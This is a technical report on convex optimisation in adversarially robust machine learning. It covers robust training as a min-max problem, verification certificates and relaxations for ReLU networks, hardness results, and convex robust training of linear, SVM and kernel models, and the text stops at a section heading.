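# Convex optimisation in the analysis of adversarially robust learning

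## Basic terms of adversarial robustness and convex optimisation

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to its input. Neural networks that classify images often lack this ability, and a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Convex optimisation deals with minimisation problems whose shape guarantees that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Attacking a classifier and proving it safe are both optimisation problems over the changes an attacker might make, but for neural networks these problems are not convex. Much of the theoretical work therefore either studies special cases that are convex or replaces the original problem with a convex one and accounts for the error.

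### Robust training as a min-max problem

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values), computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every input that an attacker may substitute for $x$, usually all points within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ in a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, so its perturbation set is a box in which every pixel can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm gives a round ball, and the $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. None of these norms matches human perception well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defends the norm ball on the more modest ground that it makes the attacker's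 power explicit and reproducible.

Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an example. Robust training puts the largest loss over the perturbation set in its place. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y_i\big).$$

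Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, organised the study of attacks and defences around this formula, which they trace back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. For a neural network, neither is a convex optimisation problem, since the inner function is not concave in the input and the outer one is not convex in the weights.

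Mądry and colleagues attacked the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss and, if the step leaves the perturbation set, moves back to the nearest permitted point. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggested to them that the problem is tractable for gradient methods. They then trained networks on the inputs that PGD found. Against the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy stayed above 89% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and was 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These accuracies were measured only against particular attacks, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not exclude isolated points of much higher loss that gradient search misses.

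### Attacks and certificates

Robust error is the share of inputs for which the classifier misclassifies at least one point in the perturbation set. An attack searches for such a point but may miss one that a better search would find. The share of inputs for which an attack finds one is therefore a lower bound on robust error.

A certificate is a proof that no point of an input's perturbation set changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and have a certificate. These inputs cannot contribute to robust error, so one minus certified accuracy is an upper bound on it. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images, an attack causes it to mislabel another 250, and a verifier (a program that searches for certificates) certifies 600 of the correctly labelled ones. Robust error then lies between 30% and 40%, with 100 images undecided.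 A stronger attack can raise the lower bound, and a verifier that finds more certificates can reduce the upper bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares verifiers this way, using PGD for the lower bound and, where this was computationally feasible, an exact solver for the true value.

Robustness certificates are usually based on margins. The margin against a rival class $j$ is the score of the true class minus the score of $j$. If the smallest margin over the perturbation set is positive for every rival, the true class scores highest everywhere in the set. A provable positive lower bound on each smallest margin is enough to show this, so a verifier can use convex optimisation to compute such bounds instead of finding the exact minima.

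### Convex sets and convex functions

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, that is, if

$$f(tx + (1-t)y) \le t f(x) + (1-t) f(y) \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A function is concave if its negative is convex. A convex problem minimises a convex function $f$ over a convex set, and each of its local minima is global. To prove this, let $x^*$ be a local minimum and suppose some permitted point $y$ had a lower value. Every point $ty + (1-t)x^*$ on the segment between them is also permitted, because the set is convex. Its value is at most $tf(y) + (1-t)f(x^*)$, which is below $f(x^*)$ for every $t>0$. Choosing $t$ small enough gives such points arbitrarily close to $x^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $x^*$ is a local minimum.

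Maximising a convex function, unlike minimising one, is not a convex problem. For example, on the interval from $-1$ to $2$, the function $x^2$ has a local maximum of 1 at the left end and its global maximum of 4 at the right. So an attacker who maximises a loss that is convex in the input has no guarantee of finding the worst point.

Rosenberg notes in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization* that the pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex, even when there are infinitely many of them. So if the loss is convex in the weights for each fixed input, the worst-case loss over the perturbation set is also convex in the weights. The trainer's outer problem therefore remains convex even if the inner maximisation is hard to compute.

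### Linear programs, semidefinite programs and weak duality

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. In a semidefinite program, the unknown is a symmetric matrix $X$. The objective and constraints are linear in its entries, and $X$ must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top X v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. The matrices that meet this condition form a convex set. For a two-by-two matrix with ones on the diagonal and $r$ off the diagonal, the condition holds exactly when $-1 \le r \le 1$.

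Semidefinite programs generally take more computation to solve, but they can handle products of variables. One replaces each product $x_i x_j$ with a matrix entry $X_{ij}$ and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. The true matrix of products is always positive semidefinite, so the replacement keeps every genuine solution, though it usually admits some false ones.

Duality turns an optimisation problem into a search for proofs. Take the linear program

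$$\text{minimise } 2x_1 + 3x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 \ge 4, \quad x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 5, \quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

Doubling the first constraint gives $2x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 8$. Since $x_2$ is not negative, $2x_1 + 3x_2$ is at least as large, so the minimum is at least 8. Adding the two constraints instead gives $2x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 9$, a better bound. In general one multiplies the constraints by non-negative numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$ and adds them up. The result is a valid lower bound of $4y_1 + 5y_2$ whenever the combined coefficients do not exceed those of the objective. The search for the best such bound is the dual problem:

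$$\text{maximise } 4y_1 + 5y_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_1 + y_2 \le 2, \quad y_1 + 2y_2 \le 3, \quad y_1, y_2 \ge 0.$$

Weak duality means that every feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the optimal value of the original minimisation problem. The dual point $(2,0)$ gives a bound of 8, and $(1,1)$ gives a bound of 9. Since $x = (3,1)$ satisfies the original constraints and has value 9, the second bound is exact.

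Suppose that $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 7$ is a classifier's margin. The dual point $(2,0)$ is not optimal, but it proves that the margin is at least 1, and anyone can check the proof with a few additions. A verifier that works on the dual can therefore stop early and still have a valid certificate. If it stopped early on the original problem, it would have only an upper bound on the minimum margin, which does not prove that the classifier is safe.

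Weak duality also holds for nonlinear problems, including, as Rosenberg notes, non-convex ones. For any problem with constraints $f_i(x) \le 0$, one can add $\lambda_i f_i(x)$ to the objective, with $\lambda_i \ge 0$, and minimise without the constraints. The added terms are zero or negative at every permitted $x$, so the new minimum is a lower bound on the original one. Convex problems usually also have strong duality, meaning that the best dual bound equals the true optimum.

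### ReLU networks, relaxation, soundness and completeness

A ReLU network alternates two operations. Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result by zero:

$$x^{(l+1)} = \max\big(0,\; W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big).$$

The last layer omits the maximum and outputs the scores. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and its value before the maximum is its pre-activation. If the set of neurons with positive pre-activations is fixed, the network becomes an affine function, a linear map plus a constant. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has up to $2^n$ such sets.

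Over a small perturbation set, many ReLU neurons are either always active or always inactive. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort neurons by a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the pre-activation. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron outputs its pre-activation unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. Both kinds are stable, and a verifier can treat them as linear. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable, and these neurons make verification non-convex. If every neuron is stable, the margin is affine in the input, and a linear program finds its exact minimum over a box-shaped perturbation set.

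A small example is a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x+2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x)$. The first neuron is stable because its pre-activation ranges from 1 to 3, and the second is unstable because its pre-activation ranges from $-1$ to 1. If the margin is $h_2 - h_1 + 2.25$, it simplifies to $\max(0,x) - x + 0.25$ on this interval. Its minimum is 0.25, so the classifier is robust.

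A convex relaxation replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger convex set. The crudest choice keeps $h_1 = x + 2$ but lets $h_2$ be any number from 0 to 1, whatever $x$ is. The relaxed minimum is then $-0.75$, at $x = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, which the network never produces together. The verifier therefore cannot certify the classifier, even though the classifier is robust. If the constant were 4 instead of 2.25, the relaxed minimum would be 1 and the same relaxation would succeed. Adding the constraint $h_2 \ge x$, one side of the triangle relaxation derived in a later section, recovers the exact minimum of 0.25.

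A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input. Relaxation gives soundness because minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum. Zhao proves soundness for deep networks layer by layer, showing that if the relaxed set contains every true activation at one layer, it still does after the next linear map and the next relaxed ReLU. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it returns exact bounds for every network and so decides every case. The crude relaxation above is sound but not complete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies any input is sound, and a relaxation is useful only to the extent that its bounds are tight.

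### The hardness of exact verification

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether the perturbation set contains a point that fools a given network is such a problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that problems of this kind are NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning they are as hard as anything in NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) later supplied a bound missing from the argument that the problem lies in NP. Verification is the opposite problem of deciding whether *every* point is safe, and it is coNP-complete, though papers often call both problems NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies the coNP version as the problem that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN solve.

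The hardness does not need a large or strange network. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, obtained it with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that contains a small ball. Their reduction starts from a graph whose edges carry positive and negative weights $w_{ij}$, and asks whether some division of the vertices into two groups makes the weights of the crossing edges sum to more than zero. They gave the network one input per vertex and built the output

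$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big(\max(0, x_i - x_j) + \max(0, x_j - x_i)\big) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|,$$

where the sum runs over the edges. Setting $x_i$ to 1 in one group and 0 in the other makes the output equal the crossing weight. They then proved that if any input gives a positive output, some division does. A fast verifier for "the output is never positive" would thus solve the graph problem, which is itself NP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) reaches the same hardness from the other side, with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, but many layers.

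If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, checking every linear piece of the network takes polynomial time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in general, under the standard assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels.

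Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Guaranteed approximation is also hard, at least in the $\ell_1$ norm. Weng and colleagues proved that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the smallest $\ell_1$ change that fools a network of $n$ neurons to within a factor of about $\ln n$. The hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) showed that some networks stay hard to verify exactly after small random noise is added to every weight and bias, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.

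These hardness results concern the worst case. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, although naive case-splitting could have produced $2^{300}$ subproblems. The theorems also do not rule out a fast verifier that is sound but sometimes fails to decide, and a convex relaxation provides one.

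### Where convexity can enter

Convexity can enter robust learning at four places, and it helps to identify the variables in each. In verification, the weights are fixed and the variables are the input and the neurons' values. A relaxation makes this problem convex but loosens the bounds. In training, the variables are the weights, and relaxing the verification problem does not by itself make training convex.

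A convex surrogate loss replaces the count of errors, which jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin changes sign, with a convex function of the score. The surrogate is easier to minimise, but its minimiser need not have the smallest robust error. It also does not make a network's training problem convex, because the score can depend on products of weights. Suppose a network has two positive weights, its score on some input is $w_1w_2$, and the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{w_1w_2})$ penalises a high score. This loss is convex in the score but not in the weights. The weights $(2, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2)$ both give a loss of about 1.31, so a convex function of the weights would be no higher than that at their midpoint, but the loss there is about 1.75.

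One remedy is to choose a model that avoids the difficulty, such as a linear classifier. Its score is linear in the weights, so a convex loss stays convex, and the worst perturbation has a simple formula. However, linear classifiers represent a smaller class of functions than networks do. The other remedy is to keep the network and rewrite its whole training problem in new variables that make it convex, which researchers have done for certain shallow networks.

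## Linear classifiers, where robust training is a convex problem

A binary linear classifier scores an input $x$ as $w\cdot x$ and predicts the sign of that score. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the margin is $y(w\cdot x)$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y(w\cdot\delta)$, which does not depend on $x$. The attacker's problem is therefore linear in $\delta$, and it has a closed-form solution.

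### The dual-norm identity

The dual norm of $w$ is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size one can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u.$$

A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cause $\varepsilon$ times as much. Since $-\delta$ is permitted whenever $\delta$ is, the attacker can always push the margin down by the full amount, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

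An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves each coordinate $i$ by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $y w_i$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The dual norm is therefore the sum of the absolute weights, the $\ell_1$ norm. An $\ell_2$ attacker does best by moving along $w$, and the dual norm is again $\ell_2$. An $\ell_1$ attacker applies the whole perturbation to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is $\ell_\infty$.

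Take $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,\,0.5)$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The margin before any attack is $2-0.5=1.5$.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst input | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.9 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt5\approx 2.24$ | (0.82, 0.59) | 1.05 |
| $\ell_1$ | 2 | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.1 |

The margin stays positive in every row, which certifies robustness in each case. The certificate is exact because the classifier is robust at $x$ if and only if $y(w\cdot x)/\|w\|_*$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. In the example, this ratio is 0.5 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 0.67 for $\ell_2$ and 0.75 for $\ell_1$. Verifying a linear classifier therefore takes one division per input and no relaxation.

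The identity also shows that even a linear model can be fragile. Suppose a linear classifier takes 784 pixels as input and gives each a weight of $0.05$ or $-0.05$. The $\ell_1$ norm of its weights is 39.2, so changing every pixel by 0.1 can lower the margin by 3.92, although each pixel contributes only 0.005.

### Why the training problem is convex

Write $m(w) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for the reduced margin. It is a linear function minus a norm, and norms are convex, so $m$ is concave. Let $\ell$ be any convex loss that never increases as the margin grows, such as the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. For two weight vectors $w$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

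$$\ell\big(m(tw+(1-t)v)\big) \le \ell\big(t\,m(w)+(1-t)\,m(v)\big) \le t\,\ell(m(w))+(1-t)\,\ell(m(v)).$$

The first inequality holds because $m$ is concave and $\ell$ is non-increasing, and the second holds because $\ell$ is convex. The min-max problem of robust training therefore reduces to minimising a convex function, the average of $\ell(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$. In the example above, the logistic loss rises from 0.20 without an attack to 0.34 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

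A loss that rises on both sides of a target, as in regression, needs a slightly different argument. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that for essentially any convex loss of the score, the worst perturbation puts the score at one end of the interval $w\cdot x\pm\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Maximising a convex function is hard in general, but on an interval it only requires comparing the two endpoints.

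### Regression and its link to regularisation

In regression the target $y_i$ is a number and the error is $r_i=y_i-w\cdot x_i$. The attacker does most damage by moving the prediction further from the target, so the worst squared error is

$$\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = r_i^2 + 2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r_i| + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

This resembles regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the average squared error, and the lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The adversarial loss differs in its middle term, which multiplies the norm by the size of the error.

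The difference disappears under some conditions. Suppose the targets are non-negative, each feature averages to zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then every $r_i$ is non-negative, and the average of $|r_i|$ equals the average target $\bar y$ for all such weights. The objective becomes the mean squared error plus $2\varepsilon\bar y\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, a penalty that depends only on the norm. For some $\lambda$ that has no closed formula, the solution under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is then also a lasso solution, and the solution under $\ell_2$ attacks is also a ridge solution. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the match holds approximately under the looser condition that the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training over a range of radii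 produced weights almost indistinguishable from the lasso's.

The two approaches part company when there are more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a solution only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Adversarial training reaches it at a positive radius. If the $n$ input vectors are linearly independent and form the rows of a matrix $X$, the interpolator with the smallest $\|w\|_*$ minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

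$$0<\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}, \qquad \hat\alpha \text{ maximises } \alpha\cdot y \text{ subject to } \|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1.$$

A single training example shows where the threshold comes from. Let $x$ have length 1, let the target be 1, and let the attack be $\ell_2$ with radius $\varepsilon$. The best weight vector is a multiple $ax$ of the input, with worst-case error $|1-a|+\varepsilon|a|$. Between $a=0$ and $a=1$ this function has slope $\varepsilon-1$, so the minimum is at $a=1$, a perfect fit, when $\varepsilon<1$, and at $a=0$ when $\varepsilon>1$. Ridge regression instead gives $a=1/(1+\lambda)$, which decreases smoothly from 1 towards 0 as $\lambda$ grows from 0.

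A minimum-norm interpolator is therefore already as robust as training at radius $\bar\varepsilon$ would make it. In most of the 2023 experiments $\bar\varepsilon$ grew as features were added, and in all of them it grew relative to the size of the inputs. But the benefit depends on matching the norms. The minimum $\ell_2$-norm interpolator can become more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks as features are added, and the bound on its loss of accuracy grows with the square root of the number of features.

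The radius in adversarial training is easier to choose in practice than the lasso's parameter $\lambda$. The standard error bounds for the lasso require $\lambda$ to be proportional to the noise level in the data, which is usually unknown. In the adversarial loss, the penalty already scales with the errors, so Ribeiro and colleagues could obtain a bound of the same order with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\ln p)/n}$ for $p$ features, whatever the noise level.

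### Solving the convex problem at scale

General-purpose convex solvers give accurate answers but become slow with many features. Gradient methods from deep learning scale better but converge slowly here, because a norm has kinks where its gradient jumps. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, removed the kinks from the classification objective with an extra variable $t$. Up to a scaling factor, they solve

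$$\min_{w,\,t}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i - t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

Since the loss never increases with the margin, the best $t$ is the smallest one allowed, and the problem is equivalent to the original. The objective is now smooth, and a projection that takes little computation enforces the constraint. After $k$ steps, the gap to the optimal value shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, or $1/k^2$ with momentum. The comparison method trains on the fast gradient sign attack, which moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, that attack is the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, so training on it also solves the robust problem, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$.

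For regression, the solver alternates between two easy steps: a ridge regression with a weight on each example and each feature, and an update of those weights from the current errors. On a task of predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their whole genomes, it converged in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a widely used general-purpose tool, had not converged after a day. The adversarially trained model's $R^2$, the share of variance it explained on test data, was 0.35, against 0.38 for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Adversarial training did better than the lasso when test inputs were adversarially perturbed at radius 0.2, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 against $-0.37$ on a dataset of abalone shellfish, but only 0.64 against 0.61 on a dataset of diamonds.

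### Support vector machines and a shared budget

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})$, plus a multiple of the norm of $w$. The usual reason for the norm term is that it limits the complexity of the classifier. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, derived it from robustness instead. In their model a disturbance moves the training points, and the total movement over all points is at most $c$:

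$$\|\delta_1\|+\dots+\|\delta_n\|\le c.$$

Moving point $i$ by $\delta_i$ raises its hinge loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The disturbance can achieve this maximum if it spends the entire budget on one point whose margin is already below 1, where every further reduction counts in full. If no linear classifier separates the training data, such a point exists for every $w$. The worst-case total is then exactly

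$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i) + c\|w\|_*,$$

which is the norm-regularised SVM.

The perturbation sets in the rest of this report give each point its own budget $\varepsilon$, and the result is different. The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ then sits inside each hinge:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

Suppose $\|w\|_*=3$ and three training points have margins 1.5, 0.3 and $-0.2$. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.7 and 1.2, for a total of 1.9. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ for each point, every margin falls by 0.6 and the total rises to $0.1+1.3+1.8=3.2$. If the points share a budget of 0.6 instead, the worst disturbance applies all of it to the third point, and the total is $0+0.7+3.0=3.7$, which equals $1.9+0.6\cdot3$. The per-point total is 0.5 lower because the first point's margin must fall from 1.5 to 1 before its hinge loss starts to rise. In general,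 no fixed multiple of the norm gives the increase under the per-point attack, because the reduction in margin that adds no loss depends on how many points lie safely beyond the margin.

The standard regulariser with $c=n\varepsilon$ is still an upper bound on the per-point loss, so an ordinary SVM with a strong enough penalty gives some protection against test-time attacks, though it may lose more accuracy than necessary. Conversely, Xu and colleagues argue that per-point budgets are far too pessimistic when the total disturbance is at most $c$, because protecting each of $n$ points against a movement of $c$ allows for a total of $nc$. The right model depends on the threat, since an attacker who can alter each test input can move every one in its worst direction, whereas random measurement noise rarely does.

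Regression has a similar pair of models. Limiting the change to each example gives adversarial training, while limiting the change to each feature across all examples gives the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso that also needs no estimate of the noise.

### Kernels

A kernel method maps the input to a possibly infinite list of features $\phi(x)$ and then applies a linear model $f$ to them. Training needs only the kernel $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. The dual-norm identity still holds if the attacker perturbs the features directly, and Xu and colleagues used this to extend their result to kernel SVMs. With some popular kernels, such as the Gaussian, the training data are always separable in feature space, so the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst case.

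Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, did the same for regression and obtained the loss $(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|)^2$, which they minimise by repeated kernel ridge regression. The bound also covers attacks on the input if no permitted change moves the features by more than $\varepsilon$. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, the squared distance between two feature vectors is $2-2k(x,x')$, so an input change of length 0.1 moves the features by about 0.14. The drawback is that the ball around $\phi(x)$ also contains feature vectors that no input produces, and the model has to be robust to those too.

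In tests on the abalone data, training with a small feature radius improved robustness and barely lowered accuracy without an attack. Under $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.1, a model trained with a feature radius of 0.01 had an $R^2$ of 0.40, against 0.26 for kernel ridge regression and 0.27 for models trained directly on perturbed inputs. Without an attack, it scored 0.56 and the others 0.57. A feature radius of 0.1 gave the best result under strong $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 0.30, but lowered the score without an attack to 0.38. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version beat direct training because it is easier to optimise. This is plausible, since the feature version computes its inner maximum exactly, while direct training has to search for one.

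Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, consider the feature-space bound often over-conservative and work with input perturbations instead. They describe that training problem as non-convex, but the non-convexity is on the attacker's side. For a fixed perturbation the score is linear in $f$, so the worst-case loss is still convex in $f$. The trouble is that nobody has an efficient way to compute it in general. Yadav and colleagues approximate it by treating $f$ as linear near each training point, with its gradient in the role of $w$. For binary labels and a loss whose slope is at most $L$, this leads to the convex problem

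$$\min_f\;\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell\big(y_i f(x_i)\big) + L\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_*\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2.$$

The approximation ignores the curvature of $f$, so a low value does not certify robustness. With more than two classes, this version of the problem becomes non-convex again.

Their experiments suggest that kernel classifiers are fairly robust even without such training. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier kept 73.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Without an attack, the same type of classifier was less accurate than almost all the other models. The attacks were also designed for neural networks, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this could make kernel machines look more robust than they are.

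### When robust learning is efficient

Kernel methods show that convexity in the weights helps little if the worst perturbation is hard to find. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) make this precise for linear classifiers, which learning theorists call halfspaces. They first assume that some halfspace has zero robust error, which is known as the realisable case.

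Their algorithm searches for a weight vector $w$ that satisfies $y_i\,w\cdot z>0$ for every training point $i$ and every $z$ in its perturbation set. There may be infinitely many constraints, but each is linear in $w$, so the set of solutions is convex. In each round, the algorithm proposes a $w$ and looks for a perturbed input $z$ that $w$ misclassifies. If it finds one, the constraint for that $z$ rules out the proposed $w$ and a region of others. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, uses these constraints to find a solution in a polynomial number of rounds.

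A separation oracle for the perturbation set is enough to find the misclassified $z$ efficiently. Given any point, the oracle either confirms that the point is in the set or returns a hyperplane that separates the point from the set. The set need not be convex, because a halfspace that is correct on a set is also correct on its convex hull, so an oracle for the hull is enough. The condition is also nearly necessary, since Montasser and colleagues proved that anyone who can efficiently compute the robust loss of every halfspace can also build an approximate separation oracle. For norm balls, the number of training examples needed grows only linearly with the dimension, as it does without an attacker.

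Label noise makes the problem harder. Under random classification noise, every label is flipped independently with the same probability $\eta<\tfrac12$. The hinge loss then goes wrong, because a point with a large correct margin incurs a large loss whenever its label is flipped, and training responds by shrinking good margins. To correct this, Montasser and colleagues use a loss that keeps falling beyond the target margin $\varepsilon$:

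$$\varphi(s)=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)(1-s/\varepsilon), & s\le\varepsilon,\\ \lambda(1-s/\varepsilon), & s>\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

For a point with a correct margin beyond $\varepsilon$, the expected loss has slope $(\eta-\lambda)/\varepsilon$ as a function of the margin. When $\lambda=0$, the loss is a scaled hinge loss, and the slope is positive, so it penalises large margins. Setting $\lambda$ slightly above $\eta$ removes the penalty, and the loss remains convex because $\lambda<\tfrac12$. If some halfspace was robust at radius $\varepsilon$ before the labels were flipped, minimising this loss over $\|w\|_*\le1$ finds a halfspace whose robust error at radius $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $\eta$ plus an arbitrarily small amount. The factor of one half can be any constant below 1. The result holds for every $\ell_p$ norm.

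Learning becomes hard again when the noise has no such structure. In the agnostic setting, where labels may be wrong in any pattern, learning a halfspace that does even slightly better than guessing is already intractable without an attacker. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, earlier work that Montasser and colleagues cite found that the computation needed to learn a robust halfspace in this setting grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Montasser and colleagues left open the intermediate case of Massart noise, where each label has its own flipping probability below a common limit.

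The problem also becomes hard again, even without noise, when the classifier is slightly more complex. A polynomial threshold function of degree 2 classifies an input by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so linear programming can train the classifier in polynomial time when there is no attacker. An attacker, however, must maximise a quadratic over a box. When the quadratic is a sum of terms $(z_i-z_j)^2$ with positive weights, this problem is closely related to the graph-division problem that makes ReLU networks hard to verify, and it is also NP-hard.

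In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) avoid the hard problem by letting the search use a larger box. Their algorithm either finds an adversarial example within radius $\kappa\varepsilon$ or certifies that there is none within $\varepsilon$. They can then learn a classifier that is robust at radius $\varepsilon/\kappa$, if one with zero robust error at radius $\varepsilon$ exists. For linear classifiers $\kappa=1$, so the learned classifier is robust at the full radius $\varepsilon$. For degree-2 polynomial classifiers they use a convex relaxation, and $\kappa$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for $n$ input coordinates.

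A factor of this size arises from semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the products $z_iz_j$ with the entries of a matrix $Z$ whose diagonal entries are at most $\varepsilon^2$. One can turn $Z$ back into a perturbation by drawing a random Gaussian vector with covariance $Z$. If the score is purely quadratic, its expected value at this vector equals the relaxed maximum. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon$, but the largest of the $n$ coordinates is typically of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln n}$, so the vector fits only in a box enlarged by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

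Some loss of radius is unavoidable for an efficient algorithm. Awasthi and colleagues proved that learning robust degree-2 classifiers is computationally hard if $\kappa$ grows more slowly than some small power of $\ln n$. If no loss of radius is allowed, it is hard even to find a classifier whose robust error is below a constant such as 20%, although one with zero robust error exists.

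## Convex losses and when they fail to minimise robust error

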